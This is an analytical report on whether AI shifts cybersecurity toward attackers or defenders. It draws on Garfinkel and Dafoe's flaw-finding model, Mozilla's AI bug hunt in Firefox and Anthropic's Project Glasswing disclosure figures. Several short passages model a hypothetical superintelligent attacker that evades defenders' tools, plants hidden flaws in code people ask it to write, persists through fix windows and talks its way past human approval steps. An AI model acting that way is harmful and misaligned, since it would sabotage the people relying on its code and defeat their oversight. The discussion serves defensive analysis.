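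Not every conflict works like this. Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and 90% of them hit, 1 missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. The ship therefore takes more damage when both sides fire more. To prevent this, the defender would have to fire so many interceptors that they would probably get in each other's way. The optimistic view of cybersecurity depends on software being more like the border than the missiles, with a limited number of gaps that stay closed once defenders close them.

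### An illustration with a hundred flaws

A hospital cares less about how many zero-days an attacker has than about whether it has any. The following calculation is a simplified illustration of that question, and the formula is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender fixes each one first with probability d, all independently. The attacker can then use any particular flaw with probability a(1 − d). The chance that it can use none of them is (1 − a(1 − d))^N, so the chance that it has at least one usable flaw is:

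P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

The table gives the results for 100 flaws when the two sides are equally good (a = d). In the last column, the attacker has to get through three independent layers of defence, each with 100 flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws expected in one layer | Chance of breaking one layer | Chance of breaking all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 63% | 25% |
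| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.09% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% | about one in a million |

A defender who goes from finding 1% of the flaws to finding 99% is no safer if the attacker improves as much. Nearly all the benefit comes from finding the last 1%. Defenders could therefore suffer years of terrible break-ins and still become safe eventually, but the break-ins don't show that safety is coming, because defenders who stall at 99% would have much the same ones along the way.

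To get the same protection, a defender has to fix a larger share of the flaws in a larger program. If a program has 100 flaws and the defender fixes 99.9% of them, a tenth of a flaw remains on average, and an equally good attacker has a 9.5% chance of finding one. With 10,000 flaws, the same fix rate leaves ten on average, and the attacker is practically certain to find at least one. The defender would have to fix 99.999% to bring that chance back down to 9.5%. This is the mathematical reason for keeping the trusted computing base small.

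### What the layers add

Three layers barely help a defender in the middle of the table. At 99.9% they cut the attacker's chance of success about a hundredfold, so layering helps most when each layer is already good.

It also depends on the attacker having no special knowledge. If a layer contains even one flaw that only the attacker can find, the attacker gets through that layer every time, however many other flaws the defender has fixed. At 99.9%, one such flaw raises the attacker's chance of breaking all three layers from 0.09% to 0.9%. Having such a flaw in two layers raises it to 9.5%, and with one in every layer the attacker always succeeds.

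Real networks also have more than one route in. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that the attacker has to complete every step of a route but can use any route. If the three-layer system had 1,000 independent routes into it, all at the 99.9% level, the attacker's chance would rise from 0.09% to 58%. This figure is too pessimistic because routes in a real network share many components. Extra routes still help the attacker, so removing connections can be worth as much as fixing flaws.

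Layers also give the defender time to notice the attack, a benefit the table leaves out. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race in which the attacker tries to get past a series of defences before the defender detects it. In this model, a small change in the two sides' relative speed matters as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks, and a defender that loses speed has to add layers in proportion to make up for it. The paper doesn't predict which side AI will speed up more, but it notes that defenders can deliberately slow attacks, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by limiting how fast data can leave. Those measures would slow a superintelligent attacker too, unless it could persuade the person or get around the limit.

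### Whether the two sides find the same flaws

The calculations so far assume that attackers and defenders search independently. Old stockpiles of zero-days offer some evidence about how often both sides find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied a stockpile of 207 vulnerabilities and their exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016. According to slides by Ablon, it came from a private research group acting as a proxy for a nation state. The Intercept (2017) reported that the exploits survived for 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted a decade or more, another quarter lasted less than 18 months, and severe flaws were fixed no faster than minor ones. After a year, outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of a given stockpile, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered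 By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

That last figure gives a rough idea of where defenders used to be in the table. If everyone searches at random, the chance that outsiders find a particular flaw in the stockpile equals the share of all such flaws they find, so the rest of the world was finding about 6% of these flaws a year. If people tend to look in the same places, the true share was even lower. Either way, defenders were near the top of the table, where more effort on both sides helps attackers. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that the flaws defenders find are mostly not the ones attackers have, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this is true when effort is low.

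Other estimates are higher. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in the Harvard study *Taking Stock* (2017), examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. RAND compared one skilled group's secret stockpile with what became public, while the Harvard study looked at reported flaws, which are probably easier to find. Motherboard also quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who thought zero-days last closer to one year than seven. But even 20% a year is far below the halfway point at which extra effort starts to favour the defender.

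All these figures describe people searching largely by hand. AI could change them by raising the share of flaws that each side finds. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, describes this as a move from sparse to dense sampling. He expects it to favour defence eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which fixes reach users too slowly, but he thinks turning flaws into working exploits mostly favours attackers. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also expects AI to help attackers in the near term, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* forecasts opportunities for offence in the short term and an advantage for defence in the long term. These forecasts are informed judgements rather than measurements, though they fit the shape of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

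AI could also make the flaws that attackers and defenders find overlap more. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that highly optimised tools might find more of the same flaws than people working in their own ways, and calculated that this would favour the defender. Buterin counts on this overlap when he expects developers to run the best tools before release. It could even let defenders avoid the middle of the curve, where they do badly.

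A superintelligent attacker could run copies of the defender's tools, ignore the vulnerabilities they find, and look for others. Its discoveries would then overlap with the defender's less than chance would predict, and the defender's fixes would eliminate few of the vulnerabilities the attacker had collected.

### An attacker who is better at searching

If the defender stays at 99% while the attacker improves until it finds all 100 flaws, the attacker's chance of having a usable one rises from 63.0% to 63.4%. When a defender has fixed nearly everything, that chance depends mainly on how many flaws remain, and an attacker that already finds 99% of them gains almost nothing by finding the rest. This may be the best argument in the model for Buterin's side, because it means a very large advantage in ability need not produce a large advantage in results.

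The attacker's ability matters much more during the transition. If the defender has fixed 90% of the flaws, an attacker who finds 1% of them has a 9.5% chance of having a usable one, while an attacker who finds them all is almost certain to have one.

The argument for Buterin's side also assumes that both sides choose from the same 100 flaws. A superintelligent attacker might recognise flaws, or whole kinds of attack, that no human or defending AI would. For each of these d is zero, and the attacker needs only one. So the size of the attacker's lead matters less than whether there are any flaws the defender can't recognise. The defender can't settle that with its own tools, though a formal proof could rule out such flaws if its assumptions hold.

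An attacker can also have an advantage over an equally capable defender because it can concentrate on one target. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, points out that the most powerful AI is becoming expensive to run. Defenders may not be able to afford to use it across their whole attack surface, while an attacker can still afford to use it on one part. For example, if a defender has 100 programs with 100 flaws each, and each side has enough money to find 100 flaws, a defender that spreads its budget evenly finds and fixes one flaw in each program. An attacker that spends its whole budget on one program finds all 100 of its flaws, only one of which the defender has fixed.

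This is less of a problem for software that many people use. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone who wants the flaws fixed as a single defender, and one thorough search by a browser's maker can protect all its users. It is a serious problem for systems that only one organisation runs, and some organisations may spend nothing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at weaker organisations, notes that the hopeful half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies only if companies invest in defence.

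The last few flaws may also take far more effort to find than the first few. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed for simplicity that discoveries grow in line with effort, but found that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern. Attackers face diminishing returns too. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives the example of criminals who hijack badly protected devices and eventually run out of easy ones. The model shows that enough effort would stop the attacks, but not whether defenders could manage that much.

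### A program that keeps changing

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real programs change every week. If a program gains five flaws a month and its developer catches 99% of them before release, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the year's 60 new flaws gets out. If the developer catches 99.9%, the chance is about 6%. A developer can therefore stay ahead of new flaws, but only by repeating every year the near-perfect results that the fixed program needed. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly say that conditions decisively favour defence if defenders find large majorities of their flaws and do so faster than new ones appear. Firefox's flaw counts are one way to check whether that is happening.

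Their model also covers only a single round in which both sides spend everything at once. They expect that several rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they have not explored this in depth. Timing could matter a lot against an attacker that needs to win only once. A flaw that the developer fixes after a week counts as a success for the defender in the final tally, but a superintelligence might need only that week to plant software that survives the fix.

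A superintelligent attacker might also add flaws deliberately if people used it to write their code. The number of flaws would then depend partly on the attacker, and the defender would be looking for flaws that the attacker had hidden well.

### Why Lohn finds no single answer

Zero-days are only one part of computer security, and Lohn's 2025 review covers far more of it. He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours offence, nine that it favours defence, and 48 claims about its general character, then asked how each would change as AI advances. He listed 44 expected effects, which do not all favour the same side, and concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour offence or defence.

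The phrase "offence-defence balance" can refer to how tempting it is to attack, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how difficult they are. AI could make break-ins rarer but each one more damaging, which would improve the balance in one sense and worsen it in another. Lohn doubts that it is very useful to decide which side the balance favours, since the aim is to push it towards defence either way.

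The shorter version of his review from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples of AI's opposing effects. AI may make networks larger and more complicated, but it may also reduce the number of connections that defenders have to watch. It can replace people who make mistakes, but AI components often have their own weaknesses. According to the report, defenders can gain more from AI than attackers do if it reliably handles their overwhelming workload and they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

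This doesn't contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe, who asked a much narrower question. They varied only the amount of effort, measured only zero-days, and left social engineering for later work. Lohn's answer is sensible for a government that faces thieves, spies and vandals with different aims. It is less satisfying when the worry is a superintelligence that wants control, because then there is only one goal to consider, and we can reasonably ask whether defenders can stop the attacker from achieving it.

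### AI attackers against AI defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defence by AI agents of equal ability in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other team's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The defender started with full control of its machine, while the attacker knew only the other machine's network address. The matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their own services stopped working.

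Across the 46 team entries, the results were:

- 25 teams (54.3%) fixed at least one flaw in their own machine.
- 13 teams (28.3%) broke into the other team's machine.
- 11 teams (23.9%) fixed a flaw and kept their services fully available.
- 7 teams (15.2%) did that and also had no intruder at any point.

The gap between 54.3% and 28.3% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0193). But fixing one flaw is a weak test of defence, because the attacker may get in through another. On the two stricter measures, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. Twelve of the matches were draws, and the most common result was that neither attacker captured anything.

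Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers. It is fairly weak evidence, even about the AI of May 2025. There were thirteen break-ins and seven complete defences, a ratio of nearly two to one, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real difference. Some of the seven defences succeeded only because the attacker never found a way in. Two of the researchers, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of this type.

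The near-parity is even weaker evidence about the endgame. When the attack began, the defenders took over machines that were already full of flaws, whereas a mature defender would have had years to search the software or replace it. Both sides found few flaws, which puts them in the upper part of the table, and parity there is compatible with any outcome at 99.9%. The main thing to fear from a superintelligence is that it would see a kind of flaw the defender can't see, and this was unlikely here because every agent ran on the same AI model.

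Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. This result probably does carry over to better defenders. A hospital can't accept a fix that stops its scanners, so d in the formula should count only fixes that leave everything else working.

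## Firefox and whether the flaws run out

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, is about as close as any real organisation comes to the defender in Buterin's argument. It has money, experienced security engineers and, since early 2026, access to some of the best bug-finding models. Firefox is also a good test of whether flaws run out, because outsiders have been reading its public source code and reporting flaws for more than two decades. In April 2026, with better models, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, up from about 20 a month through 2025. The earlier rate might have suggested that few flaws were left.

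### How the models searched the code

Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 on its riskiest code, but they raised too many false alarms. Anthropic then sent Mozilla's engineers more than a dozen flaws that Claude models had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs in web pages. Each report included a small test that triggered the flaw, so the engineers could confirm it quickly. The two companies extended the search to the rest of the browser. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, this work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, 14 of them high-severity.

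Mozilla then built a search system of its own. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* and Techzine's *Mozilla* describe how it works:

1. Engineers choose a file or function, partly by judgement and partly from automated signals, and assign it to a model on a separate virtual machine.
2. A prompt tells the model that this code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it.
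3. The model runs its test in a special build of Firefox that includes AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports an error whenever the program misuses memory. If there is no error, the model keeps trying.
4. A second model checks the result.
5. Engineers discard duplicates, judge how serious the flaw is, then write, test and release a fix.

The memory test makes the system usable because the model can't pass it with a plausible explanation alone. In *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that there had been fewer than 15 false positives. Most came from a model changing some precondition, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testing.

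When the target was Firefox's sandbox, the model started as an attacker who had already taken over the confined process that displays a web page. It could rewrite any Firefox code that ran inside that process, but it had to escape without changing the code outside.

### What they found in April

Once the system was running, Mozilla could swap in a stronger model with little effort. It found 271 vulnerabilities with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and fixed them in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41 of April's 423 vulnerabilities. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself: about a third with Mythos but fixed in other releases, about a third with other models, and about a third with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program unexpected inputs until something breaks.

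The monthly figures that the programmer Simon Willison copied from Mozilla's chart stayed between 17 and 31 in 2025. They rose to 61 in February 2026 and 76 in March before the jump in April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high-severity, meaning an attacker could trigger them when someone visits a web page. Another 80 were moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 were low. Mozilla doesn't normally build exploits to check whether a flaw could be used to break into Firefox. It looks at how the program crashes and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit any crash of a dangerous type. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to fix, but it probably overstates how many flaws an attacker could have used.

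A single high-severity flaw usually isn't enough either, because the attacker is still inside the sandbox and needs another flaw to escape. Some of these layers held up well. In JavaScript, many objects inherit their behaviour from shared templates called prototypes. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with the prototypes that Firefox's privileged code relied on, so Mozilla froze them all by default. When its engineers read the logs of the AI search, they found many attempts to escape this way, which the freeze had stopped. Anderson hoped in 2001 for single changes that would remove a whole class of flaws, and this one worked against an AI search that found hundreds of other flaws.

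The dozen reports Mozilla published show that the other layers had flaws too. They describe several ways out of the main sandbox and one way out of RLBox, a second sandbox that confines code borrowed from other projects. They also describe flaws in the code that displays web pages, which an attacker would first use to get into the sandbox. Someone who had run the same search in March might therefore have found flaws in both layers to combine.

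### Why Mozilla thinks the flaws can run out

In *The zero-days are numbered*, published with Firefox 150, Mozilla claims that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Its argument starts from the limits of fuzzing, which takes little human effort but reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Skilled people can find many of the flaws that fuzzers miss by reasoning through the source code, but this takes a lot of time. Flaws that people can find and machines can't therefore favour attackers, who can spend months looking for one, while defenders can't spend months on every part of a browser.

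If machines can find every flaw that skilled people can, the attacker loses this advantage, because the defender can search the whole program cheaply. Mozilla thinks Mythos has reached this point. Its engineers found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find but the model couldn't.

Mozilla also hadn't seen Mythos find anything that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doubts the prediction that future models will discover new forms of vulnerability beyond our understanding. Firefox is complex but "not arbitrarily complex", because people designed it in modules so that they could reason about whether it works correctly.

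Any program of fixed size has a finite number of defects, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also requires defenders to find nearly all of them, and to do so faster than programmers add new ones. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, came closer to claiming this when he told Wired that automated tools can now cover, as far as Mozilla can tell, "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs". Jacobs quotes the remark in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*. Holley presumably meant every kind of flaw rather than every individual flaw, because two weeks after Firefox 150 came out Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs in the browser.

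Finding no flaws beyond human ability is weak evidence that none exist. A model about as good as an elite researcher would find the sort of flaws that elite researchers find, whether or not there are harder ones. We would need to see what a much stronger model finds in the same code.

The point about modules is better, but some of Mozilla's own examples count against it. A 15-year-old flaw in the way Firefox handles one HTML element appeared only when a web page combined unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. A program with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 166 million groups of three, so people may understand every part and still be unable to check how they all interact. Mythos found this flaw and engineers could follow the explanation, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from this how many flaws remain that depend on stranger combinations.

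### The counts after April

If Mozilla had removed most of the flaws in April, later releases should have needed far fewer fixes. Version 150.0.1, released a few days after Firefox 150, fixed another 28 flaws, according to OpenNET's *Обновления Firefox 150.0.1 и Chrome 147.0.7727.137 с устранением критических уязвимостей*. The numbers published after that are hard to compare.

The June figure below comes from Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026). The July and August figures are counts of the entries in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 153* (2026) and *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 154* (2026). The September figure comes from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), and the October figure comes from Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. The two November figures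 come from Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) and IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button*.

| Firefox release | Date (2026) | Published vulnerabilities | How Mozilla listed its own memory flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 16 June | 42 | Many flaws to an entry |
| 153 | 21 July | 63 | Many flaws to an entry |
| 154 | 18 August | 58 | Many flaws to an entry |
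| Probably 157 | Late September | 76 | Uncertain |
| 159 | 27 October | 167 | One entry per flaw |
| 160 | 10 November | More than 100 | One entry per flaw |
| 161 | 24 November | 110 | One entry per flaw |

Much of the rise from 58 to 167 may come from a change in how Mozilla lists flaws. It used to group the memory flaws that its own staff found into a few large entries. In Firefox 150, three such entries covered 316 flaws. By October it was publishing a separate entry for each flaw. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain the change and warn that these counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to publish the flaws they find themselves. Mozilla also sped up its releases in September, and the latest versions have come out every two weeks instead of every four or five.

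April and November are probably the fairest months to compare, because both figures count flaws individually. The two main releases in November fixed more than 210 flaws, leaving out the smaller updates on 3 and 17 November. That is about half of April's 423, but about ten times the monthly average for 2025. The rate seems to have fallen from its peak, but seven months later Firefox was still far from running out of flaws that people and models could find. Mozilla was also looking much harder than in 2025, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Firefox had become less safe.

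### Old flaws and new ones

The argument about finite defects depends heavily on whether the later flaws were old ones that the April search had missed or new ones that programmers had added since. The summer advisories provide some evidence. Mozilla maintains some older versions of Firefox for organisations that don't want frequent changes, and its grouped entries list which of these versions had the same flaws. In both July and August, one group of flaws was also present in the version based on Firefox 115, from 2023. Another group was present in the version based on Firefox 140, from 2025, but not in the older one.

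So in August, four months after the April search, Mozilla was still fixing flaws that were at least three years old. These flaws were in the code when Mythos examined Firefox, so Mythos must have missed them, unless Mozilla already knew about them and was slow to fix them. The sizes of the groups haven't been published, so we can't tell whether old flaws were most of the total or a small remainder. A steady count could therefore mean that Mozilla is slowly working through a huge number of old flaws or, which would be much better news, that it has fixed nearly all of them and is now mostly catching new mistakes.

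In July Mozilla also had to rush out fixes for two critical flaws because somebody had published exploit code for them. The Hacker News' *Firefox, Chrome, Adobe, and VMware Updates Fix Multiple Critical Security Flaws* (2026) reports that one was in the component that runs WebAssembly, a fast format for web programs, and the other in the protection that keeps websites apart. Mozilla knew of no attacks that used them. But if the flaws dated from before April, the search had missed both.

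### Who found the later flaws

Outsiders reported nearly all the flaws that Mozilla listed individually in July and August. Mozilla's own finds were mostly in the grouped entries, so the summer figures can't show who found more. Of the 167 flaws in the October release, Mozilla found 102, OpenAI found 41 and independent researchers found 24.

OpenAI's contribution grew quickly. One of its researchers, Amy Burnett, has three entries in the July advisory and five in August's. Tamindir counts nine for her in the release of 13 October. Two weeks later, 41 entries came from OpenAI, 34 of them credited to Codex Security, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated all 41 high-severity. By then, Mozilla's own staff had been searching Firefox with leading models for about eight months.

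Some of the 41 flaws may have been in new code, and Mozilla might have found others itself a few weeks later. Even so, a second well-equipped searcher was still finding many that the first had missed. Mozilla did better on sandbox escapes, where its staff found 12 of the 13 fixed in that release and OpenAI found none. This suggests that the two were looking in different places or were good at different things. An attacker with a third set of tools might find flaws that both had missed.

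The kind of flaw also seems to depend on who is looking. In October, 97 of the 167 flaws were use-after-free errors, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already given up. AddressSanitizer detects such errors reliably. In August, though, Mozilla described only about a dozen of the 54 individually listed flaws, most of them from outsiders, as memory errors. Most of the rest let a website see data it shouldn't, gain extra powers or get around a protection. (Mozilla's short labels sometimes give the effect of a flaw and leave out the cause, so this is a rough count.)

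Grinstead's account of the search system may explain the difference. He said it filters out false positives very well when success is clearly defined. Memory errors meet that condition because the tool either reports an error or it doesn't. Nothing crashes when a browser shows one website's data to another, so someone first has to specify that this should never happen. Models can find such flaws too, and Opus 4.6 found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed. But the memory errors could run out long before the others, and the total would then fall without much change in what a clever attacker could use.

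### Whether old code has run out of flaws before

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied the same question in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for checking their code unusually carefully, over fifteen versions and seven and a half years. People reported 140 vulnerabilities in that time, 62% of which were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became rarer, with strong statistical evidence, but the decline was slow. Half of those eventually reported had gone unreported for at least the first 2.6 years of the study.

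This is evidence for Mozilla's view from long before AI could help. A year earlier, Rescorla had doubted that finding flaws did much to reduce the number left, but the OpenBSD figures suggest that it does if people keep looking for long enough. The code also changed fairly slowly, with about 61% of the lines in the last version studied unchanged since the first, so there was time for the number of old flaws to fall. Firefox, by contrast, now has a new main release every two weeks.

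The study counts only reported vulnerabilities, so a falling rate could mean either that few remained or that the people looking had found most of what their methods could find. Finding out which is true would require searching with a better method.

### When a better searcher arrives

Firefox's history shows that a low count of flaws can be misleading. In April 2026, different searchers found flaws that had been in the code for 15 and 20 years. The code had changed little since 2025, when a count of perhaps 20 flaws a month could have suggested that two decades of work had left only a small, steady supply.

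Work with Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, and later work with Mythos found 271. This twelvefold increase may not be due to the better model alone, because Mozilla had also built its search system in between and ran it on many machines at once. Even with Opus 4.6, the new system found what Mozilla called an impressive number of unknown flaws. Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant, complained that Mozilla never published a comparison of Mythos with cheaper models or existing tools. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* reports that he put two of Anthropic's cheaper models into his own search system and found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes, for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched flaws that Mythos had found.

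Ottenheimer meant this as criticism of the publicity around Mythos, and it is a fair criticism. If he is right, cheap models can find some of the same flaws, which helps poorer defenders and attackers alike. But the overlap is interesting for another reason, because it offers a way to estimate how many flaws are left. Biologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. In the same way, if two independent searches of the same program each find 100 flaws and 50 of these are the same, each search has found about half of the total. That makes about 200 flaws altogether. The two searches have found 150 of them, and about 50 are left:

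estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

A sample of eight is far too small to show that Mythos had found only about a quarter of the flaws, as two matches would imply, particularly if some of the other six weren't real flaws. Mozilla's advisories can't supply a better estimate, because they mostly show who gets credit for a flaw, not how many people found it. A useful experiment would be to run each new model on the same frozen version of Firefox and publish how many of the flaws it finds are new and how many earlier models had already found. If three or four generations of stronger models found almost nothing new, that would be much better evidence that the flaws are running out than any falling count in the releases.

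Even this method would tend to underestimate how many flaws remain. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but two similar models will probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Their results then overlap heavily, so the program appears to have few flaws left. The flaws that both models miss are the ones that would matter against a superintelligent attacker.

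Mozilla's argument about the gap between people and machines has the same difficulty. Mythos may have closed that gap, but a superintelligence would open another. Mozilla has to answer that a superintelligence would find few further flaws, because the browser is simple enough for people to understand. This may be true of Firefox, but nobody has yet tested it with a model far better than people.

### Code that people no longer understand

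Mozilla qualified the claim that the defects are finite. It warned that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their flaws may grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. Mozilla considers it essential that people can still understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

This condition is serious because Mozilla's main reason for thinking that Firefox has no hidden alien kinds of flaw was its human design. A browser largely rewritten by AI might work better and have fewer ordinary mistakes, but its makers could no longer give that reason.

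The amount of new code is a problem even if the code stays readable. As of May, Mozilla planned to have its models check every change before it becomes part of Firefox, as well as search the existing files. If AI lets programmers write much more code, that check will have to catch a larger share of their mistakes just to keep the number of new flaws from rising.

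## Project Glasswing and the time it takes to fix things

Mozilla could fix 423 flaws in a month because it controls Firefox's code, employs engineers to repair it and can send updates directly to users. But most software contains code that other people maintain, often as volunteers, and runs on machines whose owners decide when to update. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, gives some idea of how long repairs take under these conditions.

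### Access for chosen defenders

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations and withheld it from the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the first partners. The programme had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

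Mythos could build complete exploits by itself, and Anthropic thought no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also expected other companies to develop similar models soon. Anthropic restricted access so that the makers of the most widely used software would have a head start.

The partners searched their own systems. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, the free, shared code on which most other software depends. Each possible flaw in that code goes through up to five stages:

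1. **Candidate.** The model reports something that looks like a vulnerability.
2. **Confirmed.** One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. **Reported.** The project's maintainers receive a private report. Some maintainers ask for everything at once, so their reports skip the outside check.
4. **Fixed.** The maintainers release a corrected version.
5. **Installed.** The people who use the software update their machines.

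The May figures for reports and fixes below come from a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quotes the dashboard's totals as of 22 May. The November figures come from the latest version of the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
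| Confirmed as real | At least 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

(The 1,587 covers only candidates that Mythos had rated high-severity or critical, so the full number was higher.)

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, maintainers received roughly 650 reports a month and fixed about 100. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped searching. That estimate is too pessimistic, because many of the reports were only weeks old in November and Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix. Even so, finding flaws no longer seems to be what limits the repair of open-source software.

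### What the larger numbers mean

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a much larger figure. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own open-source scans found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were high-severity or critical.

The 129,000 figure comes from Anthropic, but it is a survey result that outsiders can't check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says the data came from 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered.

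Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released for all these flaws, or about 7% of the number of flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share fixed may be higher. Even so, large companies with paid engineers also appear to have found flaws much faster than they released fixes.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, thinks the programme's results don't match its publicity. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes, using the public ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. The ledger is probably out of date, since Anthropic's dashboard reports 629 fixes and Garrity found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Both 217 and 629 are a small fraction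 of the findings.

Garrity also noticed that the ledger's duplicates rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November. The increase mainly reflects Anthropic tidying its records, since the company's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity instead took it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first, which would be important evidence about how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws.

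In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a response to the May report, Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. The ledger partly addresses his objections by listing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the full report on each finding, so that anyone can check that the report hasn't been altered when Anthropic publishes it. But the ledger has 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic reveals the details only when a flaw's disclosure period ends.

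### Why reviewing and repairing take so long

The outside firms have to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report that a busy stranger can act on. Between May and November they reviewed at most 4,600 candidates, while the models added about 15,000. Anthropic and the firms also have yet to report many confirmed flaws because they lack the capacity.

In October Anthropic began offering OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings directly to maintainers who want them, without human review. This removes the wait for review but gives maintainers more to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's count covers the 34 that have been made public. Of those, Stenberg decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities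 and six were real but minor, and he had yet to judge the other nine.

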